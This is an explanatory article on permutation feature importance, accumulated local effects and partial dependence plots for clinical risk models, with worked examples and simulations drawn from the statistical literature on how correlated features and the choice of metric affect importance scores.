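# Permutation feature importance and accumulated local effects for explaining clinical risk models

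## Clinical risk models and what importance scores and effect plots show

Permutation feature importance and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots describe how a trained prediction model uses its inputs, and medical researchers apply both to clinical risk models. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's prediction error after an analyst shuffles one input's values among patients without changing the model. The curve in an ALE plot shows how predictions change, on average, as one input changes.

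A clinical risk model is a fitted function that turns a patient's features into a predicted probability or score for an outcome. A feature, also called a predictor or covariate, is one input, such as age or serum creatinine. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the diagnostic model ADNEX as its running example. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use that probability to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery at 10% or above.

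### Training, testing and measuring accuracy

A learning algorithm uses the records of patients whose outcomes are known to search for the function that minimizes a measure of error, called the loss, on those records. A flexible algorithm can fit the records too closely. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, and it can keep splitting until each group holds a single patient. Such a tree predicts every training outcome perfectly but may predict poorly for new patients, a failure known as overfitting.

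Researchers therefore test a model on holdout data from patients whom they keep out of training. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) suggest, as a rule of thumb, using two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. They also note that one split gives only one estimate of the error, so many studies use cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Holdout patients from the same hospitals and years still closely resemble the training patients, so external validation uses patients from another place or period. ADNEX's developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

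Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A patient who dies after a predicted risk of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and one who dies after a predicted risk of 0.2 adds 0.64. A lower Brier score is better, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score 0.25 if half of them had the outcome and 0.09 if one in ten did, so a score of 0.09 is much better than that model's in the first case and no better in the second.

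The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the external test. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although no woman would then come near the 10% threshold. ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low overall, though by much less, as the test group contained 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. If shuffling a feature worsens the calibration but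 barely changes the ranking, permutation importance will therefore be high when measured by the Brier score and low when measured by the AUC.

### Why some models need a separate explanation

Logistic regression, the traditional form of a clinical risk model, has coefficients that a reader can interpret one at a time. It sets

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the features. One more unit of feature $x_j$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$, the odds ratio, whatever values the other features have. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of age would mean odds about 5% higher for each extra year and about 65% higher for each extra decade.

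A single small decision tree is also readable. Wright and colleagues fit one to 270 patients with suspected heart disease. Its first split is on a thallium stress test, a scan of blood flow to the heart. Of the patients with a normal result, 22% had heart disease, compared with 74% of the rest. A random forest, however, averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the patients. Boosted trees are built in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. In both, one feature may appear in hundreds of splits, at different thresholds and below different earlier splits, so there is no single number to look up for that feature.

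Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums. Even a small network with ten features and two hidden layers of 100 units has 11,301 parameters. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) explains that inspecting them one by one is futile because a large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

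Less readable models are sometimes less accurate than readable ones. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator compared three models for predicting heart attacks, using 10,000 synthetic patient records modelled on British primary care data. The random forest had an AUC of 0.96 and the neural network 0.80, compared with 0.90 for logistic regression, the most readable of the three. Where a less readable model offers a negligible gain in accuracy, using a readable one avoids the need for a separate explanation.

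Permutation importance and ALE plots are meant for cases where a complex model is worth using. Both are post-hoc, meaning that an analyst applies them after training without altering the model. They are also model-agnostic, because they require only that the analyst can feed in feature values and collect predictions. The same procedure therefore works on a regression, a random forest or a neural network. Other methods work with only one kind of model. For example, impurity importance in random forests adds up how much each feature's splits improved the sorting of patients during training, and it does not apply to neural networks.

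### Importance and effect

A question about how a model uses creatinine may be about importance, meaning how much the model's accuracy depends on creatinine, or about effect, meaning how the predicted risk rises or falls as creatinine increases. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, group the common methods this way, with permutation importance as a measure of importance and ALE and partial dependence plots as descriptions of effect. Permutation importance requires recorded patient outcomes because it compares them with the model's predictions, while an ALE plot uses only the predictions.

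Wright and colleagues computed permutation feature importance and accumulated local effects (ALE) for a random forest trained on 80% of their heart disease patients. Shuffling the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy, an X-ray examination, raised the classification error by about 87%, more than shuffling any other feature. This score does not show whether a higher number of vessels raises or lowers the predicted risk. The ALE plot for age shows both direction and size, with a predicted probability at age 60 about 1.8 percentage points above average, but not how much worse the forest would predict without reliable ages.

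Published studies often give only the ranking of features by importance. For a linear model of hospital admission among elderly British patients, *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) lists prescription codes and a marker for being housebound among the top features by permutation importance. The score does not show whether being housebound raises or lowers the predicted risk. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), importance scores also leave out the values at which a feature starts to matter and interactions between features. For example, very low and very high levels of serum potassium are both dangerous, so a good model might have a U-shaped curve for potassium, but a single importance score would not show that shape.

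A feature can also affect a model's predictions strongly and still have almost no permutation importance. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome unrelated to any of 20 features and trained boosted trees on a small sample. The model overfitted, so its predictions varied with the features. Permutation importance on test data was still close to zero for all of them, because none helped to predict new cases. An effect plot for such a model could slope steeply even though the slope reflected only noise in the training sample.

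### The model, the data and the body

Findings from these methods describe the model. They may also describe the data, meaning how features and outcomes are associated among patients, but they don't necessarily show what makes people ill or keeps them well. For example, the heart disease forest's average predicted risk fell between the ages of 30 and 43. This is correct as a description of the model but unreliable as a description of the data, because few patients were under 40, and those few had more heart disease than young people in general, probably because of how the study selected its patients. The biological claim that hearts grow healthier through a person's thirties has no support.

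A feature can also be informative in the data when the model doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They divided the credit for the predictions among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory. One version of the method ignores correlations between features, and it gave BMI exactly zero credit because the model never used it. A second version accounts for those correlations, and it gave BMI some credit because BMI carries information about the features the model did use. Both results are correct, but a hospital auditing the model needs the first, while a researcher looking for markers of mortality may prefer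 the second.

Freiesleben and colleagues call these two aims model audit and scientific inference, and criticize much research on explanation methods for conflating them. Inference about the data also requires a model that predicts well on new patients, because the behaviour of a poor model reveals little beyond the model itself. Drawing conclusions about the body from the data further requires causal assumptions, which neither permutation importance nor an ALE plot supplies.

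### Dependence, distributions and interaction

BMI could receive credit in the second analysis only because features carry information about one another, as clinical features nearly always do. For example, the kidneys clear both urea and creatinine from the blood, so both levels rise when the kidneys fail. The usual measure of such a link is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and captures how closely two features follow a straight line.

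Dependence is broader than correlation. Two features are dependent if knowing one changes, in any way, what to expect of the other. Independent features have zero correlation, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose a model uses body temperature and a severity score that adds points for temperatures too far above or below normal. If the readings are spread evenly around normal, the correlation between temperature and these points is zero, even though the temperature determines the points exactly. A table of correlations would not show this dependence, and Molnar and colleagues recommend adding at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence.

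The marginal distribution of a feature is the spread of its values over all patients, ignoring the other features. Its conditional distribution is the spread among patients who share given values of other features. For example, most patients on a general ward may have near-normal creatinine, but most of those with a urea of 40 mmol/L, several times the normal level, will have high creatinine. The two distributions are the same if the features are independent, and they differ more as the dependence gets stronger.

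In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, or whether it adds anything once the others are known. No single importance score can measure both. For example, urea could easily be associated with the disease but add nothing if creatinine already carried the same information.

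Two features interact in a model if the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. High urea with high creatinine suggests failing kidneys, while high urea with normal creatinine may point to dehydration or bleeding in the gut, so a model might reasonably add a different amount of risk for the same urea in the two cases. Interaction differs from dependence, and either can occur without the other. Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example with two independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they predict it perfectly. Logistic regression includes an interaction only if the analyst specifies it, whereas trees and neural networks can learn interactions from the data.

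### The partial dependence plot

Before ALE, the standard effect plot was the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. It is a curve of the average prediction when the analyst sets one feature to each value in turn for all patients. For feature $j$ at value $x$,

$$\widehat{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{f}(x,\ \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j})$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the model and $\mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for all of patient $i$'s features except $j$. To draw the curve for urea, the analyst writes 5 mmol/L into every patient's record, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the predictions. Doing the same at 10, 15 and so on gives the remaining points.

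A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can hide an interaction. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, one feature lowered the outcome in about half of the cases and raised it equally strongly in the rest, depending on a second feature, so its curve was almost flat.

Dependence between features causes a different problem for partial dependence plots. They average over the marginal distribution of the other features, so the average at a urea of 40 assigns that value to every patient, including those with healthy kidneys and normal creatinine. The model must then extrapolate to combinations that its training data hardly contain. In Wright and colleagues' heart data, the partial dependence at age 70 likewise includes peak heart rates that only much younger people reach. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes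 ALE plots as a replacement for this reason, and bases them on the conditional distribution instead. In the heart disease forest, however, the two curves for age had nearly the same shape, despite strong correlations between age and other features. Wright and colleagues suggest that the correlated features may have similar effects and interact little, or that the forest may not have captured their correlation adequately.

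## How permutation importance is computed and what the score means

The central step in permutation importance is shuffling a feature's column, which randomly reassigns its values among patients. The column still holds the same values, so the feature keeps its marginal distribution. For example, a dataset with 300 patients recorded as over 75 still has 300 after age is shuffled. However, a patient's recorded age no longer carries information about that patient's outcome, so the model loses whatever accuracy it gained from using age.

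The procedure has five steps, which follow the outline in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the user guide to a widely used machine learning library for Python:

1. Score the fitted model on a set of patients with a measure such as the Brier score. This is the reference error.
2. Shuffle one feature's column at random, leaving the outcomes and all other features in place.
3. Feed the altered records to the same model and compute the error again.
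4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with fresh shuffles and average the errors.
5. Subtract the reference error, restore the column and move on to the next feature.

With $K$ shuffles, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$PI_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{j,k} - e$$

where $e$ is the reference error and $e_{j,k}$ is the error after the $k$-th shuffle of feature $j$. For measures where higher is better, such as the AUC, the analyst subtracts the shuffled score from the reference score instead, so that a positive importance always means a loss of accuracy.

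The method takes little compute because it only needs new predictions and doesn't retrain the model. Ten features with 30 shuffles of each require 300 extra rounds of prediction. In the scikit-learn example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes and explains 36% of its variance among holdout patients. Shuffling BMI lowers that figure by an average of 18 percentage points over 30 repeats, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 9.

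### A worked example

Four invented patients are enough to carry out the calculation by hand. Let $A$ be 1 for a patient over 75 and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be 1 for a patient with high blood lactate, a common sign of severe illness. Suppose a fitted model predicts the risk of death as

$$\text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.3L$$

The last two columns of the table give each patient's squared error averaged over all possible shuffles of one feature.

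| Patient | $A$ | $L$ | Died | Predicted risk | Squared error | Age shuffled | Lactate shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| Mean | | | | | 0.115 | 0.315 | 0.115 |

The Brier score on the real records is 0.115. Two of the four patients are over 75, so a random shuffle gives each patient an even chance of receiving $A = 1$. Half the time, patient 1 keeps a predicted risk of 0.8, with a squared error of 0.04. Otherwise the predicted risk is 0.4, with a squared error of 0.36, so the average squared error for patient 1 is 0.20. Repeating this calculation for the other three patients and averaging over all four gives an expected Brier score of 0.315 after shuffling. The importance of age is therefore 0.315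 − 0.115 = 0.20.

A single shuffle can give a very different score. If the two older patients swap ages with the two younger ones, the Brier score rises to 0.515 and the importance is 0.40. If every patient ends up with their original age, the importance is 0. The four remaining arrangements give 0.14, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.26. Averaging over repeated shuffles removes most of this variation.

Lactate has an importance of 0, although high lactate adds 30 percentage points to any patient's predicted risk. Lactate is unrelated to death among these four patients, since one of the two with high lactate died and so did one of the two without. The real lactate values are therefore no more useful to the model than shuffled ones.

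A score of 0 also does not show that a feature is harmless. If the analyst replaced the lactate term with its average contribution of 0.15, the Brier score would fall from 0.115 to 0.0925, so lactate makes these predictions worse. Shuffling does not detect this because it replaces one set of uninformative values with another.

### Contribution to accuracy, not use

Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, not how much the model uses it. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes closer to measuring use, because it divides each prediction's difference from the average prediction among the features, without using the outcomes. In the four-patient model, lactate moves every prediction up or down by 0.15 and age moves it by 0.20. Lactate is therefore three quarters as important as age by SHAP, but its permutation importance is zero.

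Molnar and colleagues found the same gap in a realistic algorithm when they simulated pure noise. Permutation importance on test data was close to zero for all 20 features, but SHAP showed that the boosted trees used several of them.

Molnar and colleagues recommend permutation importance on unseen data for questions about how well a model generalizes, and a measure based on predictions, such as SHAP, for questions about what its predictions depend on. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model's predictions depend on ethnicity. A permutation importance near zero would not rule this out, because the model could raise the predicted risk for one group without becoming more accurate.

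A low score is also weak evidence about a feature's value to other models. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature with low importance in a poor model could be very important in a good one, and recommends checking the model's accuracy on holdout data first. For instance, a linear model cannot learn a U-shaped relationship between serum potassium and risk, so potassium may have low importance in that model but high importance in a more flexible one.

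### Breiman's version for random forests

Leo Breiman introduced both random forests and permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the patients drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. These out-of-bag patients serve as the tree's test set. After growing each tree, Breiman's program shuffled one feature's values among that tree's out-of-bag patients and recorded the tree's classifications. Once the forest was complete, the program assigned each patient the class with the most votes from trees that had not trained on that patient. The feature's importance was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate over the out-of-bag rate without shuffling.

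In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue was about as accurate as one that used all 16.

However, misclassification is a coarse measure. If shuffling lowers a patient's predicted probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted class and the error stay the same. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler later dropped misclassification because it was too volatile when there are many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

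Software now computes several different quantities under the same name. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined four popular packages and found three definitions:

- **Error of each tree, out-of-bag patients.** The program computes the rise in error separately for every tree and averages the results.
- **Error of the whole forest, out-of-bag patients.** The program shuffles separately for every tree but averages the trees' predictions before it computes the error.
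- **Error of the whole forest, separate test set.** The program shuffles a test set once and passes it through the complete forest. This is the general procedure described above, and scikit-learn uses it.

Bénard and colleagues proved what each definition converges to for squared error as the sample grows. If the features are independent, the per-tree and test-set versions both converge to twice the explained variance that would be lost without the feature. The out-of-bag version for the whole forest converges to half that value. In that version each tree sees a different shuffle, so averaging the trees cancels the random errors from the shuffled values and leaves only the loss of information. Two packages can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of two for equally good forests.

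The randomForest package also divides the score by its standard deviation across trees. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable because an irrelevant feature may have a standard deviation close to zero and so receive a high normalized score.

### The switched loss and model reliance

A definition that works for any model has to shuffle the inputs to the model as a whole, not to its separate trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give one based on pairs of patients. Take two patients at random, $a$ and $b$. Predict the outcome of patient $b$ from $b$'s own record, but with the feature of interest copied from patient $a$, and compare the prediction with $b$'s actual outcome. The expected loss over all such pairs is the switched loss:

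$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y_b,\ f(X_{1,a},\ X_{2,b})\right)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f$ the model, $Y$ the outcome, $X_1$ the feature of interest and $X_2$ all the other features, and the letters $a$ and $b$ show which patient each value comes from. The ordinary expected loss, with nothing switched, is $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the ratio of the two, and note that an analyst could use the difference instead:

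$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad MR_{\text{difference}}(f) = e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$$

A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss stays the same. Wright and colleagues reported an 87% rise in classification error for the number of major vessels, which is a ratio of 1.87.

For one model on one dataset, the ratio and the difference rank features identically because every feature is scored against the same reference loss, but they can disagree when comparing models. If scrambling age raises one model's Brier score from 0.02 to 0.04 and another's from 0.10 to 0.15, the first model relies on age more by the ratio (2 against 1.5) but less by the difference (0.02 against 0.05). Readers therefore can't interpret a reported score without knowing which form it takes.

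Fisher and colleagues estimate the switched loss from $n$ patients by averaging over all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different patients, whereas Breiman used a single random shuffle. The four patients above form 12 pairs. For age, the switched loss is 0.382, so the difference is 0.267 and the ratio is 3.3. For lactate, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

The difference for age is larger than the 0.20 found by shuffling because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one patient with their original value. The average over all shuffles is therefore $(n-1)/n$ times the average over pairs. This matters for four patients, but for 1,000 the gap is only 0.1%. When there are too many pairs to compute, the analyst can split the patients in half and swap the feature's values between the halves.

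Fisher and colleagues developed the ratio to compare all the models in a Rashomon set, which is a set of models of a given kind with nearly the same accuracy. These models may rely on a feature to very different degrees.

### Interactions and direction

Shuffling a feature destroys its interactions as well as its separate effect, so the score includes both, according to the lecture slides in LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. This is easy to calculate in Ewald and colleagues' example, an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two independent features is present. A perfect model for this outcome has a Brier score of 0. Shuffling either feature in a large sample gives half of the patients the wrong value, and the model predicts the wrong outcome for those patients. Each feature therefore has an importance of 0.5, although neither helps predict the outcome without the other.

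The two scores sum to 1.0, four times the perfect model's advantage of 0.25 over predicting the average risk for everyone, so permutation importances are not shares of a total. The sum is this large because both features receive full credit for the same interaction, and because each score is twice the accuracy that the model would lose without the feature. For independent features, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) links the score to the total index, a measure from the study of computer simulations. The total index is the part of the outcome's variance that remains when every feature except one is known, and it also counts an interaction in full for each feature involved.

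The score does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, because a loss measures only how far a prediction is from the outcome. Suppose the analyst recodes age in the four-patient model so that $B$ is 1 for patients aged 75 or younger. The formula becomes $0.5 - 0.4B + 0.3L$. The age coefficient is now negative, but every prediction is the same as before and the importance is still 0.20.

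A negative importance, or a ratio below 1, means that the model predicts better with scrambled values than with real ones. Fisher and colleagues explain that this can happen when a model treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated although they are negatively correlated. If the coefficient of $A$ were −0.4 in the original formula, the importance of age would be −0.20, because the model would assign lower risks to the older patients, who died. Small negative scores also arise by chance. Some shuffles of lactate give −0.09, although its average score is 0.

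### The choice of metric when outcomes are rare

The same shuffle gives a different importance score for each measure of accuracy, and the ranking of features may also change. In the scikit-learn guide's example, the importance of sex is clearly above zero with mean squared error but not with mean absolute percentage error. According to the guide, such differences can be large when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as death is in most clinical datasets.

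Classification error is a particularly poor choice for rare outcomes. If 5% of patients die, a forest that predicts survival for everyone has an error of only 5%. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, explain why importance scores then fail. The forest predicts death only for patients with a very specific combination of values. Shuffling rarely produces this combination in a survivor, so the predictions for survivors hardly change. Shuffling can destroy the combination in a patient who died, but the forest had identified few of those patients before shuffling, and they make up a small part of all patients.

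Janitza and colleagues simulated datasets with 15 features related to the outcome and 50 unrelated ones, and reduced the share of patients with the outcome from 50% to 1%. When 1% of 500 patients had the outcome, importance based on classification error separated the related from the unrelated features no better than chance, while importance based on the AUC still separated them to some extent. With 1,000 patients, both versions worked well as long as at least 10% had the outcome.

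Average precision is another common measure for rare outcomes, closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, the analyst lists the patients from highest to lowest predicted risk. At each patient who had the outcome, the analyst notes the proportion of patients listed so far who had it, then averages these proportions. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an average precision about equal to the outcome's frequency. An example in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, has an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32.

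When a patient without the outcome is ranked directly above one with it, swapping them improves the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but improves average precision more near the top. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*.

This difference can reverse a ranking of features. Suppose two of 100 patients die and a model ranks them 1st and 20th by risk. Shuffling respiratory rate moves the first patient down to 5th, and shuffling albumin moves the second down to 60th.

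| | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.908 | 0.550 |
| Respiratory rate shuffled | 0.888 | 0.150 |
| Albumin shuffled | 0.704 | 0.517 |
| Importance of respiratory rate | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| Importance of albumin | 0.204 | 0.033 |

By the AUC, albumin is ten times as important as respiratory rate. By average precision, respiratory rate is twelve times as important as albumin.

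The Brier score also gives little weight to changes among low-risk patients. Raising a survivor's predicted risk from 0.01 to 0.03 adds 0.0008 to the squared error, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 adds 0.20. When the outcome is rare, most predicted risks are close to zero, so the change from 0.01 to 0.03 could still move a patient past hundreds of others in the ranking and affect the AUC.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Average precision suits a team that can visit only the few patients at highest risk, while the AUC suits comparing models without a specific use in mind. McDermott and colleagues reject the widespread belief that average precision is generally better for rare outcomes. They also show that average precision can favour improvements in groups where the outcome is more common. Importance based on average precision may therefore favour features that help to rank patients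 within a high-risk group, even if other features matter more for everyone else.

Permutation importance is easiest to interpret when it uses the same performance measure as the rest of the evaluation. *Dynamic and Baseline Multi-Task Learning for Predicting Substance Use Initiation*, which models when adolescents first use drugs, emphasizes the area under the precision-recall curve because the outcomes are rare. But it measures permutation importance as the fall in AUC, so the features it ranks highest may not be the ones that contribute most to its precision-recall results.

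### Training data and holdout data

An analyst can shuffle a feature's values among the training records or among holdout patients, and the choice can change the importance score. The difference is clearest for an overfitted decision tree that predicts every training outcome perfectly, because shuffling any feature it uses can only make those predictions worse. Even a column of random numbers will appear important on the training records if the tree split on it. On holdout patients, the same column has an importance of about zero because it does not help predict their outcomes.

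Scores from training data mix real predictive value with overfitting, while scores from holdout data measure how much each feature helps the model predict outcomes for new patients. According to the scikit-learn documentation, features that are important in the training data but not in holdout data may be causing the model to overfit.

Clinical studies have computed permutation importance on both test and training data. *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction* reports the fall in AUC over 30 shuffles of the test set. *Using machine learning models to predict post-revascularization thrombosis in PAD*, a study of blood clots after procedures to reopen leg arteries, computes the fall in AUC on the training data. Its ranking shows which features the models relied on to fit those patients, and some of that fit may not carry over to others.

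Setting patients aside as holdout data leaves fewer for training, which is why Bénard and colleagues prefer out-of-bag patients for random forests. Fisher and colleagues prove that when the training data is used to estimate how much a model relies on a feature, the error is limited if the sample is large enough relative to the complexity of the models. That may justify using training data for a regression with a few features and thousands of patients, but not for a flexible model and a small sample.

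The score also depends on which patients are in the holdout set. On a ward where everyone is over 75, shuffling $A$ changes nothing, so its importance is zero even if the model depends on it in the general population. A feature can therefore lose its importance when a model moves to another hospital, even if the model and the biology stay the same.

### An exact result for linear models

For a linear model and squared error, Fisher and colleagues express the difference form of model reliance in terms of the coefficients. With coefficient $\beta_1$ for the feature of interest and $\beta_2$ for the others,

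$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = 2\beta_1\left\{\text{Cov}(Y, X_1) - \beta_2'\,\text{Cov}(X_2, X_1)\right\}$$

The part in braces is the covariance between the feature and the outcome minus the other features' contributions. In the four-patient example, age and lactate are uncorrelated, so only the first covariance matters. It is 0.25 for age and 0 for lactate, so the importances are 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 2 × 0.3 × 0 = 0. These equal the averages over all shuffles.

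The formula becomes simpler if the coefficients come from least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the part in braces equals $\beta_1$ times the variance of $X_1$. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, state the result as a sum over patients. Divided by the number of patients, the expected importance is

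$$\mathbb{E}[PI_j] = 2\hat{\beta}_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$$

The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the forests. Replacing a feature with its average would increase the expected squared error by $\hat{\beta}_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, and replacing it with another patient's value doubles that increase, because that value varies too. Squaring the coefficient removes its sign and means that a feature with twice the coefficient of another and the same variance has four times the importance.

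The variance makes the score depend on how common a condition is. Suppose one condition affects 2% of patients and raises predicted risk by 30 percentage points, and another affects 50% and raises it by 10. Their importances are about 0.0035 and 0.0050, so the common condition ranks higher even though the rare one raises predicted risk three times as much in a patient who has it.

The result holds only for squared error on the data used for fitting. It fails for the four-patient model, where it would give lactate an importance of 0.045 instead of 0, because that model's coefficients do not come from least squares on those patients. It also does not apply exactly to logistic regression, because the predicted probability is not a linear function of the features. The result does not depend on correlations between features, so two strongly correlated features receive the same scores as two independent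 ones with the same coefficients and variances. Hooker and Mentch found that this is not true for random forests and neural networks.

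## Why shuffling correlated features can mislead

Analysts shuffle a feature to break its link with the outcome, but shuffling also breaks its link with every other feature. When features are correlated, this can make importance scores too high, because the shuffled records may describe patients who could not exist, and the model's predictions for them may be badly wrong. Scores can also be too low, because a model that relies on several near-copies of one measurement loses little accuracy when the analyst shuffles only one.

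### Impossible patients

Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Suppose a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column randomly reassigns those 50 entries among all 1,000 patients, so about 25 go to men. The importance of pregnancy then depends partly on the risks that the model predicts for pregnant men, although the training data contained no such patients. These predictions are extrapolations, and they depend more on the learning algorithm than on the data.

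Shuffling laboratory values rarely creates impossible records, but it can create many implausible ones. If two normally distributed features on the same scale have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one of them leaves about 41% of records with a larger gap between the two values than 99% of real patients have. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is only 7%.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) argue in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis. Shuffling a feature leaves the structure of the data intact only if the feature is independent of both the outcome and all the other features. A feature can therefore get a positive score because it is related to the other features, even if it adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. They cite a study of hospitals in which complication rates after surgery were correlated with death rates,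 but the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were. If a model already includes severity of illness, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions, but shuffling may still give the complication rate a high score.

### The ten-feature simulation

In a simulation, the correct importance of each feature is known in advance. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of Hooker and Mentch's paper that a journal published in 2021, generated outcomes from ten features with the formula

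$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so the exact result for linear models gives these correct scores and ranks, where 1 is the least important:

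| Feature | Coefficient | Correct importance | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1.0 | 0.167 | 6 (tied for 4 to 8) |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

Hooker and colleagues simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 observations each. On each, they trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear regression. They computed importance by shuffling the training data and also recorded the forests' out-of-bag scores.

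When all ten features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the correct order, including the ties. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still gave the correct order. The forests and the neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$. Ranking them above $x_9$ is a large error, since the correct score of $x_9$ is 44% higher than that of $x_1$.

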